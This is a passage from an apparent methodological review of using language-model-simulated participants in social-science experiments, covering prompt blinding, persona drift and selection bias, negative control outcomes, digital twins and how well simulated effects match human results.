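Their prompt changes the role and the information together, so either could be responsible for the improvement. The role alone can matter. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, either as a person from a given country or as a forecaster predicting that person's answer. Forecasting brought GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B closer to the human answers. For GPT-5.4, the average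 distance fell from 0.313 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasting made practically no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These distances, too, measure error in the answers themselves, not in the estimated effect of an intervention.

Kong and colleagues come closer to separating the two changes. They kept the model in the role of a customer and added an introduction explaining that the study varies the price across 11 levels and that the question put to the customer is part of it. GPT-4o's inverted U became a steadily falling curve, from nearly 100% buying at the lowest prices to around 40% at the highest. In its reasoning, the model now took a price of zero to mean the product was free. Information about the design can therefore correct the curve's shape without switching the model's role to an expert.

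The prompt can also reveal the expected result to the model. *Is this the real life?* (2024) found that simulated conversations reached their goals more often when a single model controlled both speakers, because it used knowledge that neither speaker should have had. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of a line after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt presented the task as routine, but did so in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, often after stating the correct answer. About 37% of human participants' answers conform. Naming the experiment barely affected two Llama models.

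Gui and Toubia's prompt mentions no famous experiment or hypothesis, so it reveals less than Bose's. But economics textbooks include the rule that people buy less when prices rise, and if the prompt makes clear that this is a pricing study, the model may reproduce the textbook curve. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that the model simulates buyers accurately, and a harder test is whether the curve falls as steeply as the human one.

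The objection is more serious for some uses than for others. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) argues that staying convincingly in character is no evidence of behaving like a real person, so a company that only wants to know how many customers would leave after a price rise loses little by asking for a forecast instead of simulating them. A developer who wants simulated users to talk to two versions of a health coach cannot replace those conversations with an expert's estimate, and anything the prompt reveals about the test may affect how the users talk.

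Unblinding also makes the answer depend on the experiment described in the prompt. In the first version of their paper, Gui and Toubia (2023) warned that it yields only an effect conditional on the particular design, though they considered this useful for exploring the effect's direction. Eight dollars may look expensive if the prompt says that prices range from 0 to 10 dollars, and cheap if they range up to 80. The simulated effect of the same price rise could therefore differ between the two prompts, even though a shopper in a store has no such range in mind.

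### Newer models and harder decisions

Kong and colleagues ran the grocery simulation on five models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. None of them reproduced the human pattern with the blind prompt, but all five did when the prompt described the design. Better reasoning evidently had not led the newer models to interpret a price given without explanation as an intervention. The most recent of the five, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these results don't settle how models from late 2026 interpret the same prompt.

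Describing the design to the model worked less reliably when participants had to reason about each other. In one experiment, inventors seek funding for products whose quality investors cannot see. Some inventors choose whether to offer investors a refund bonus if funding falls short, while others have the bonus assigned by chance. Human investors funded good inventions more often when inventors could choose, because offering a bonus is riskier for someone with a bad product. GPT-4o produced the opposite result both with the blind prompt and with the design described. It matched the human result only after Kong and colleagues also told it to update its beliefs with Bayes' rule and compare expected payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the human result once the prompt described the design, and Claude 4.0 Sonnet matched it even with the blind prompt.

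Instructions about how to reason are a questionable remedy when nobody has run the experiment. Kong and colleagues derived theirs from the published explanation of the human result, but a researcher testing a new intervention usually wants to find out whether such an explanation is true. For new experiments, Kong and colleagues recommend basing the instructions on pilot studies or on the theory being tested. If the instructions come from the theory, the simulation partly assumes what it is supposed to test.

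Kong and colleagues also argue that the models were not simply recalling published results, since the same models failed with the blind prompt. Bose's finding weakens this argument. The group had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's answers until the prompt named the experiment, so a model that fails with a blind prompt may still recall results when given a more informative one. When Bose replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols but still named the experiment, conformity fell from 83.3% to 39.2%, so part of the effect depended on the familiar version of the task. Changing an experiment's content in this way tests for recall more directly than withholding its design.

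## Checking that both arms contain the same simulated people

Some researchers think running the same persona through both arms overcomes the problem that nobody can observe both potential outcomes for a real person. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, a review of language models in communication research, write that showing the same simulated person several versions of a message makes counterfactual experiments "potentially more valid". Ming (2025), in *Quantifying the Lifelong Impact of Resilience Interventions via Agent-Based LLM Simulation*, goes further and claims "perfect counterfactual control".

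Ming wanted to know how resilience training affects people over a lifetime, far longer than an ordinary trial lasts. The simulation used four copies of each of 2,500 personas, which specified traits such as social class at birth, personality, working memory, race and region. Two copies received the training, one at age 6 and the other at age 18. It consisted of instructions such as to treat setbacks as opportunities to learn. The other two copies received sham training at the same ages, which told them to describe their feelings in detail. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote each copy's response to one life event a year until age 65, and a second model converted the responses into changes in wealth, health and other outcomes. Copies trained at 6 ended up 43% richer than their sham-trained counterparts, and copies trained at 18 ended up 20% richer.

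The confidence intervals were extremely narrow because Ming compared copies of the same persona. Narrow intervals mean that another run of the simulation would probably give a similar answer, but not that the copies differed only in their training. Ming warns against "spurious precision" but doesn't consider that the copies may have stopped being the same person, which is Lin and colleagues' main objection to such experiments.

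### How a model fills in the rest of a person

In Lin and colleagues' example of the two health coaches, the persona is described only as "a 30-year-old man". With the technical coach, the model may portray him as a serious athlete, since athletes are more likely to have such conversations. With the general coach, it may portray someone less active. If the general coach gets the higher rating, the reason may be that it is the better coach or that the less active man is easier to please.

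As with the prices in Gui and Toubia's grocery simulation, the model receives the intervention before it fills in the unstated traits. It makes those traits fit both the intervention and the stated traits, and then produces the outcome.

Let L be the stated traits, X the person's full set of traits, A the intervention and Y the outcome. The average outcome in arm a is then

real trial: E[Y(a) | L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | L)

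simulation: E[Y | A = a, L] = Σₓ E[Y | A = a, X = x, L] × P(X = x | A = a, L)

The two lines differ only in the last factor. In the trial, it is the mix of people who fit the persona. In the simulation, it is the mix of people who fit the persona and would be talking to this particular coach. Subtracting one simulated arm from the other gives the observed effect, which contains a *selection bias* if the two mixes differ:

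observed effect = true effect + selection bias

Some invented ratings out of 10 show how large this bias can be.

| | Technical coach | General coach |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from athletes | 6 | 5 |
| Rating from less active men | 8 | 7 |
| Share of simulated men who are athletes | 80% | 20% |
| Average simulated rating | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Athletes and less active men both prefer the technical coach by one point, but in the simulation, the general coach averages 0.2 points higher. Lin and colleagues calculate the selection bias by keeping the coach the same and swapping the users. The technical coach averages 6.4 with its own users and would average 7.6 with the general coach's users. The general coach averages 6.6 with its own users and would average 5.4 with the technical coach's users. In both cases, the technical coach's users lower the average by 1.2 points, so the selection bias is −1.2.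 The true effect is −0.2 − (−1.2) = 1.0.

User drift can exaggerate an effect, shrink it or, as here, reverse it. The effect corrected for drift still depends on the four ratings at the top of the table, so it is wrong if real athletes would rate the coaches differently.

Ming's copies could have drifted in the same way. The personas specified social class but not, for instance, how supportive the parents were, and the model may associate a habit of learning from setbacks with supportive parents. The prompts also included research findings, such as that highly resilient people are 20% less likely to develop depressive symptoms after losing a job. This finding is worded as an association, and people may be resilient for many reasons that also protect them from depression. If the model applies the figure to someone who has only had the training, it treats the association as a causal effect.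 Ming checked the simulation by showing that resilience before the training predicted mortality about as strongly as in published studies, but a model that made this mistake would also pass that check.

### Traits that the intervention cannot change

Researchers can't list everything a model assumes about a simulated man, but they can ask him questions. Lin and colleagues use *negative control outcomes*, an idea from epidemiology. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the epidemiologists who popularized the term took inspiration from laboratory scientists, who repeat an experiment without its key ingredient or measure something the treatment cannot affect. If a difference still appears, something other than the treatment must have caused it.

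A good negative control outcome for a simulation needs two properties:

- **The intervention has no effect on it in real people.** "How motivated are you to exercise?" fails because a good coach may increase motivation.
- **It depends on the unstated traits that may drift.** "Are you a US citizen?" passes the first test but reveals little about whether someone is an athlete.

"Have you ever run a marathon?" has both properties. A conversation can't change whether the man has already run one, and athletes are much more likely to have done so.

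The researcher puts the question to the simulated participants in both arms and compares the answers using the *total variation distance* (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|

Here Z is the answer to the control question, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The distance is 0 if each answer is as common in one arm as in the other, and 1 if the arms have no answers in common.

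Suppose half of the athletes and 5% of the less active men have run a marathon. With the shares in the table, 41% of the technical coach's users and 14% of the general coach's users answer yes, so

TVD = ½ × (|0.41 − 0.14| + |0.59 − 0.86|) = 0.27

Now suppose that 96% of the athletes and 94% of the less active men are citizens. The shares answering yes are 95.6% and 94.4%, so the TVD is only 0.012. The simulated men and the selection bias of −1.2 points are the same as before. A TVD can therefore reveal drift, but you can't convert it into a number of points to subtract from the effect.

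### Adding traits until the arms match

To reduce drift, Lin and colleagues state more traits in the persona, as Gui and Toubia did with covariates. The difference is that they get the values of these traits by questioning the simulated participants. The researcher first chooses a number of trials, T, and the largest acceptable distance, ε. The procedure then works as follows:

1. Begin with a short description of each persona, such as age and sex.
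2. Run each persona through both arms T times. Record the outcome and the negative controls in separate copies of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence another.
3. Calculate the TVD between the two arms for each persona.
4. Average these distances over all personas, and stop if the average is no larger than ε.
5. Otherwise, ask about one or more further traits, again T times in each arm.
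6. For each persona, pick one of the 2T answers at random.
7. Add this answer to the persona in both arms, then return to step 2 with new conversations. Stop after a maximum number of rounds even if the distance is still too large.

In the coaching example with 30 trials per arm, 24 of the technical coach's users and 6 of the general coach's users would describe themselves as athletes. Since that is 30 of 60 users, the persona has an even chance of becoming an athlete, and the result applies with both coaches. Adding only a few traits per round saves computing, limits how far the added details narrow the population, and keeps the prompts short, since models perform worse with long ones.

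The even chance comes from the two coaches, not from data about real men. If only 10% of 30-year-old men are serious athletes, about half of the adjusted personas will still be athletes, and the average effect will be wrong if athletes respond differently from other men. Lin and colleagues checked this for Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and found that some characteristics of the whole simulated population changed from round to round. A researcher with survey data on how much men of this age exercise could draw the trait from the survey instead, or reweight the personas afterwards to match the real population.

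### Leading statements and biased recommendations

Lin and colleagues tested the procedure on six models: two versions of Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B. For five of them, they based personas on the ages and sexes of 100 real people and ran 30 trials per persona in each arm, or 6,000 simulated interactions per round. For Gemini 3 Flash, they used only 10 personas and 5 trials, or 100 interactions per round, to reduce computation.

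The first test was an opinion survey. Simulated participants in one arm read that many people see border security as a top concern, and those in the other read that immigrants contribute to the economy and that reform should come before enforcement. Both groups then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. The negative controls were citizenship, race, party, political ideology and views on five other issues, such as climate change and gun violence.

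The other two tests imitated trials of an AI assistant. The simulated participant asked for a book or a film, and an assistant discussed one title for several turns, with instructions to be biased for or against it. The participant then rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls were citizenship, race, party, ideology and whether the participant had already heard of the title.

All three tests showed drift before any adjustment. In the opinion survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but Gemma-3-4B drifted much more. In the film test, Gemma-3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B drifted very little. Lin and colleagues suggest that weaker models drift less because they are worse at inferring what kind of person would be in a given conversation. As possible support, they report that these two models were also the worst at recalling the persona's stated traits after the book conversations.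 But Gemma-3-4B's large drift in the opinion survey shows that weaker models don't always drift less. The tests covered six models, and their results don't show whether the far stronger models of late 2026 drift more.

Lin and colleagues first added general traits (region, income, education and marital status). In the opinion survey, these increased the distance between the arms for several models, including Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3. They then added religion and religious attendance, which reduced the distance for many models in all three tests. The last 20 questions were about the topic of each test, such as whether the participant worked in an industry that employs many immigrants, or read reviews before choosing a book. As these were added, the distance fell further and then levelled off.

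Lin and colleagues compare the initial increase to a known problem in statistics, where controlling for some background variables but not others can make a bias worse. The traits that caused the increase are the ones researchers most often put in personas, so a conventional demographic persona may make the arms less comparable than a shorter one. But the order of the traits was fixed, as in Gui and Toubia's test of covariates, so the results don't show whether the later traits would have worked without the earlier ones.

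Adjustment was less reliable in conversations than in the survey. It clearly reduced drift for Gemma-4-31B in both the book and film tests, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-3-4B with books, and for both versions of Qwen3 with films. The distance hardly changed for GPT-OSS-20B. The model's poor recall of the persona may be one reason, since a trait it stops recalling during a conversation can't keep the arms alike.

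Other experiments also suggest that adding detail has limits. Ren and colleagues measured a similar kind of drift when they changed a trait in the persona rather than a message. After they added long life stories to personas with a stated lack of preference, unrelated choices still shifted in 40.5% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model. They also told models to apply the changed trait only where it was relevant and otherwise to make an ordinary choice. This reduced drift over ten-turn conversations in all eight commercial models they tested, but only three kept it very small throughout without weakening the trait's intended effect.

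### What a small distance can hide

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, warn that a negative control can miss a real bias or indicate one that doesn't exist. The bias in the control may be small even when the bias in the outcome is large, as with the citizenship question above. Lin and colleagues ran into this problem in the book test, where the demographic controls for some models barely differed between the arms, but the estimated effect kept changing as Lin and colleagues added traits.

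More revealing questions have the opposite problem, because the intervention may change real people's answers too. One control question in the opinion survey is how much priority the government should give to terrorism. The statement in favour of border security mentions national security, so real people who read it might also rate terrorism as more urgent. A difference between the arms on this question could therefore be a realistic response rather than drift. Questions about race and citizenship avoid this problem, but they reveal less about someone's politics.

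Refusals can also hide drift. GPT-OSS-20B often declined to answer some of the control questions, and Lin and colleagues counted these refusals as "Unknown". If 80% of the simulated men in both arms of the coaching example refused to say whether they had run a marathon, the TVD would fall from 0.27 to 0.054 with no change in the men. If the model refused more often in one arm than in the other, the TVD could rise without any drift.

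Chance also inflates the distance. Suppose the true answers to a yes/no question are evenly split in both arms, so there is no drift. With 30 trials per arm, the measured TVD will still average about 0.10, because the two samples rarely match. With the 5 trials used for Gemini 3 Flash, it will average about 0.25. Averaging over many personas doesn't remove this error, because distances are never negative and so can't cancel out. A researcher who set ε at 0.05 would add traits to correct drift that doesn't exist.

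This noise also depends on how predictable the answers are. If 95% of simulated participants give the same answer, 30 trials per arm produce an average TVD of only about 0.04 by chance. Adding traits to a persona tends to make its answers more predictable, so part of the decline in TVD over the rounds may come from lower noise. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that chance inflates TVD, but their procedure doesn't subtract this inflation.

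The researcher can measure the noise by running the same arm twice and comparing the answers. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues consider such a comparison necessary before interpreting any difference between copies of a persona (*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, 2026). Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what counts as a null result. In a simulation, that means choosing ε before seeing the distances, preferably taking the measured noise into account.

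More trials also won't help if a model reports a trait correctly but doesn't choose accordingly, which Ren and colleagues saw in 515 of 800 tests. Their experiments on the models' internal workings suggest why. Blocking *attention* (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) between the changed trait and the options reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%. Blocking the trait's influence on how the model processed the stated lack of preference didn't reliably reduce them. The trait therefore seems to interfere mainly while the model is comparing the options. For example, a simulated man might say in both arms that he has never run a marathon, yet still rate the technical coach as an athlete would.

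### When the estimated effect stops changing

In Lin and colleagues' tests, the estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled. They interpret the early changes as a sign that drift had distorted the original estimates, since adding traits should make little difference if the arms already contain similar people. But adding traits can also change the overall population, or lead the model to give too much weight to whatever the persona now mentions, as it did with the competitor's price in Gui and Toubia's grocery simulation. Lin and colleagues also say that a stable estimate may still be biased.

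The adjustment could even remove part of a real effect. In the opinion survey, the added traits included whether participants believed the borders were secure and how they thought immigration affected the local economy. Lin and colleagues asked about these beliefs after showing the leading statement, which may work by changing them. If the statement leads people to give immigration a higher priority by convincing them that the borders are insecure, then holding that belief the same in both arms removes part of the statement's effect. The TVD might fall and the estimate might stabilize, but the estimated effect would be too small. Facts that predate the statement are safer to add, such as whether the participant has ever lived abroad, which was another of the added traits.

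A stable estimate isn't always informative. Gemini 3 Flash's estimated effect in the opinion survey started near zero and, after some changes, settled at zero. The small sample may have contributed, but Lin and colleagues think the more likely reason is that Google trains Gemini to stay neutral on sensitive topics. If so, the stable estimate reflects that training and can't be used to judge whether the statements would sway real people.

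Lin and colleagues show that adding traits can make the two arms more alike on the negative controls. They don't show that it brings the estimated effect closer to the human one, because they didn't test the statements or the biased recommendations on real people. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read one of the two statements and checking whether the adjusted simulation predicts the difference in their answers better than the unadjusted one. Kutzner and colleagues propose a similar comparison, using groups of people who match the personas, and suggest also checking whether the simulation correctly ranks the groups by how strongly they respond.

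## Errors that differ between groups and individuals

A simulation may have the same people in both arms and still portray some kinds of people better than others. Suppose a message adds 0.5 days of exercise a week among both the younger and the older members of a health insurer. A language model simulates an effect of 0.8 days for younger members and 0.2 days for older ones, so its errors are +0.3 and −0.3. If half of the members are young, the errors cancel and the simulated ATE is exactly right:

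error in the ATE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0

At another insurer, where 80% of the members are young, the same model overstates the effect by 0.18 days:

error in the ATE = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × (−0.3) = 0.18

The second insurer would therefore be wrong to trust the model just because it worked for the first. If the first insurer uses the simulated effects to decide whom to message, it might also wrongly leave out its older members, who would benefit as much as the younger ones.

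### Averages, effects and variation

Someone who calls a simulation biased against older members could mean any of three things:

- The model gets the group's average response wrong. Older members exercise on 3 days a week without the message, but their simulated average is 2. If the simulated average is also one day too low with the message, the effect is still right.
- The model gets the group's effect wrong, as with the 0.2 days above. This can happen even if its control-arm average for older members is perfect.
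- The model loses variation within the group. If half of the older members never exercise and the rest exercise on 6 days a week, a simulation in which all of them exercise on 3 days has the right average but describes nobody.

When simulated responses vary too little, they can distort an effect even if the averages in both arms are right. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the outcome to compare studies that use different scales. If the message adds 0.5 days and the real standard deviation is 2 days, the standardized effect is 0.25. With a simulated standard deviation of only 1 day, it would be 0.5.

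A simulation can also have too little variation within groups and too much between them. Suppose a population is half Democrats and half Republicans, who average 6 and 4 on a ten-point question, with a standard deviation of 2 within each party. The simulated averages are 7 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each party. Across both parties, the standard deviation is 2.2 for the real people and 2.1 for the simulated ones. A researcher who checked only this overall spread would think the simulation was nearly perfect.

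Real simulations show signs of both errors. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to answer some questions almost unanimously.

### Digital twins and the people they model

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more information about each person solves these problems. Its participants were Americans who had already spent almost two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other traits. The researchers created a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers into a prompt for GPT-4.1. They then ran 19 new preregistered studies with 1,784 of these people and asked the twins the same questions. The studies covered 164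 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers, as a fraction of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome.

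| Source of the simulated answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 sounds respectable until one sees that random answers reach 0.629. The full twins were only 0.014 more accurate than a generic model, and their lead over personas with 14 demographic traits could easily be chance. (The generic model's correlation is above zero because people in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

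The extra data helped more with the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this is possible with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

Park and colleagues found much higher correlations for their interview-based twins, but they compared answers across questions for each person. A twin could do well on that measure just by agreeing with the statements most people agree with. A company that wants to predict which people are more likely to buy a product should look at the correlation across people.

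The correlation of 0.20 is low partly because people are hard to predict from this kind of data. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data plus real answers to each new question. Even with answers from 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins, which had seen no answers to the new questions, did as well as this model with about 180 people's answers. They can therefore be used to rank people roughly without collecting those answers, but not to learn what a particular person thinks.

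Other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall. The best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero. The study doesn't cover the stronger models of late 2026.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds. The first is *insufficient individuation*. The twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the generic model's answers than to the people's, with average gaps of 0.175 and 0.252 of the scale, respectively.

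The second is *stereotyping*. The full twins were even closer to personas with only demographic traits, at 0.132. The researchers take this as a sign that the model relied on demographics and neglected the rest. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, and a person's answer also includes chance variation that no twin could predict. The small gain in accuracy from hundreds of extra answers is better evidence, but the conventional model also gained little from them.

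*Representation bias* means the twins portray some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Lost variation may explain part of this. If the twins rarely give extreme answers, they will be less accurate for people who do.

The fourth distortion, *ideological bias*, pushes most twins in the same direction. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and were more accepting of algorithms that make hiring decisions. This bias cancels out when the two arms are compared if it is equally strong in both.

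*Hyper-rationality*, the fifth, can directly affect the estimated effect. Twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly, and they did not show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but worse one appears beside it. They showed a strong *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic, widely published experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model probably learned the classic result from its training text. A researcher who tested the twins only on the classic experiment would conclude that they respond to defaults as people do.

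### Why a larger simulated sample doesn't help

A simulated participant costs very little, so a researcher may be tempted to make up for poor answers with a great many of them. For an average over n independently simulated people, the expected squared error is

expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose the simulated average is 0.3 days too high and the standard deviation is 2 days. With 100 simulated people, the expected squared error is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. With 10,000, it is 0.09 + 0.0004 = 0.0904, and it stays above 0.09 however many people are simulated.

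The larger sample can also be more misleading. With 100 simulated people, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.39 days on either side of the estimate and contains the true average roughly two times in three. With 10,000, it extends only 0.04 days on either side and almost never contains the true average. The same applies to a simulated effect if it is biased.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, observed this limit in surveys on party preference, immigration and religion, and in Chinese social media users' reactions to the stock collapse of Luckin Coffee. They increased the number of simulated people and measured the total variation distance between the simulated and human answers. The distance fell quickly at first, because chance inflates it in small samples, then levelled off above zero at around 50 to 100 people.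 When they replaced the simulated answers with samples of real ones, the distance kept falling towards zero.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports the same pattern. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 percentage points. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in such results, but this one matches the formula's prediction.

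Richer personas can reduce bias, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues gave the models more and more facts about each person. In 26% of the steps they tabulated, the match with individual answers and the match with the population's answers moved in opposite directions. In one case, doubling the number of facts helped Qwen3-235B guess more people's views on immigration correctly, but the share of simulated people who called the impact of immigration "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the human share of 31%.

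Choosing the model that predicts individuals most accurately can mean choosing one that removes the variation between them. Suppose 60% of a group would answer yes to a question, and nothing in the personas shows which 60%. A model that always answers yes is right for 60% of the people, but it makes the group unanimous. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time reproduces the group's split, but on average it is right for only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the people.

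### Which groups models simulate worst

Errors within groups can be far larger than the error in the total. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes a study in which simulated answers to familiar political questions came within 4 points of the human totals, but the error averaged 10 points within subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of that 30-point error may come from the human survey, since averages for small groups are noisy.

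In its digital-twin study, Verasight found errors of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents, but only 6.6 for the whole sample. Some of the group errors must have cancelled out, as in the example with younger and older members, because the overall error would have been at least 10.4 points if they had always been in the same direction. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, also found large errors for Republicans, as well as for Black adults.

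*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares many more groups. It combines 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The model receives a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and predicts what share of the group chose each answer. A prediction scores 100 if it matches the human distribution and 0 if it is no better than giving every option the same share. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8.

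The researchers then asked five of the best models about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49, and compared the scores with those for the whole population on the same questions. Scores fell by an average of 9.9 points when people were described by how religious they are, 5.0 when described by their politics, 1.5 by age and 1.2 by gender. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the drops are probably smaller on ordinary questions. They also described people by only one trait at a time, because the surveys had too few people with particular combinations, such as older Latina women. A model that does well for women and for older people could still do badly for older women.

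SimBench also offers a possible reason for lost variation. *Instruction tuning* is the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a helpful assistant. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after it. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where most people agree, but lowered it on the most divisive questions. They argue that this training rewards a single best answer, so the model learns to neglect other answers that many people would give. However, they took the untuned models' predictions from next-word probabilities and asked the tuned models to state percentages, so the change in method may account for part of the difference. These results are also no reason to prefer untuned models in general, since the best one scored only 15.9.

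### Who responds more?

These group comparisons all measure answers rather than the effects of an intervention. To test whether a simulation correctly predicts which groups respond more to it, researchers need human experiments that estimate the effect for each group.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assessed GPT-4's predictions both overall and within demographic subgroups in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study of 70 survey experiments. Measuring accuracy within each subgroup can reveal, for example, that a model works for white Americans but not for Black Americans. But high accuracy in every subgroup doesn't show that the model can predict which group responds more. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 2, 4 and 6 points among men and by 4, 8 and 12 points among women. A model that predicts 2,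 4 and 6 points for everyone has a perfect correlation with the effects in both groups, yet it misses that women respond twice as strongly. A better test is to compare the simulated difference between the groups' effects with the difference observed in people.

The difference may not matter much if most groups respond alike. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) defends simulation on these grounds, citing four prominent experiments whose effects went in the same direction in very different countries, a pattern associated with small differences in how people respond. In its own tests, on biases that favour hawkish foreign policy, simulated participants matched the human result in all three experiments on individuals. In experiments on groups making decisions together, the effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Such a simulation could be useful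 to a researcher who only wants to know whether a message works at all, but these results provide little evidence of how well it would do when one group responds more than another.

Results on *interactions*, where the size of an effect depends on something else, are less encouraging. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. The 47% doesn't directly measure how well GPT-4 identifies which groups respond more, because the second factor in an interaction can be another part of the experiment instead of a personal trait. But a difference in effect between men and women is also an interaction, and it is probably no easier to simulate.

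Evidence from different countries is mixed. In the vaccination trials that Batistoni and colleagues simulated, payments worked better in Ghana than in Sweden, but GPT-4o predicted that they would reduce vaccination in Ghana. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 directly forecast the results of field experiments. It was right about 78% of the time, but less often for experiments outside the West or on gender. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues have tried to make models better at simulating experiments by fine-tuning them (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, 2025).

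The people who are easiest to influence may also differ from one question to the next. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compares how 526 people and their simulated counterparts changed their beliefs on a range of questions. Differences between personas explained less than 1% of the variation in these changes, which means few people could have shifted consistently in one direction across questions. A simulation that correctly identified who responds to one message might therefore not help much in choosing the audience for the next.

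Measuring which group responds more also requires many more human participants than measuring the average effect. In an experiment with two groups of equal size, the difference between the groups' effects has twice the standard error of the average effect. To measure a difference half as large as the average effect with the same relative precision, researchers need 16 times as many participants. If 1,000 people are enough to test a simulated average effect, testing a simulated difference of this size would take 16,000.

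## How closely simulated average effects match measured ones

Average effects are easier to check than differences between groups because many published experiments already report them. A researcher can repeat an old experiment with simulated participants and compare the results, as Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer did for 70 experiments in a 2026 *Nature* study.

### Seventy survey experiments

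The 70 survey experiments had nationally representative American samples. The original researchers had preregistered them, filing their plans in advance, which left less freedom to report only the results they liked. In a typical survey experiment, people read a short text and answer questions about it. This suits a language model because the whole intervention fits in a prompt.

The archive contains 469 effects. GPT-4's simulated effects, the differences between its answers in different conditions, correlated strongly with the measured ones. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* reports a correlation of 0.81, calculated from the released predictions for 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Simulated effects from prominent open-weight models also correlated highly with the measured ones.

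GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, which are hard to match because averaging many people's guesses cancels some of their individual errors. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the study that combining the model's predictions with the human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had already found similar accuracy in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's direct forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

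The sizes were much less accurate. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the 70 experiments, by a factor of about two according to Bickley.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also simulated 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions side by side, like the trial of 53 programmes for gym members. The correlations between simulated and measured effects were lower here, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

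Some of the drop may occur because a correlation depends on how much the true effects vary as well as on the size of the model's errors. Suppose a model's predictions typically miss by 2 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, the correlation is 4 / √(4² + 2²) = 0.89. If the interventions are more alike and the standard deviation is only 1 point, the correlation falls to 1 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.45, with errors of the same size. Someone choosing between 20 versions of the same message is in the second situation, so a correlation calculated across very different experiments overstates how well the model would predict which version works better.

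### Right order, wrong size

Suppose the health insurer is considering four messages and has three simulations of their effects. The table gives invented effects, in days of exercise per week.

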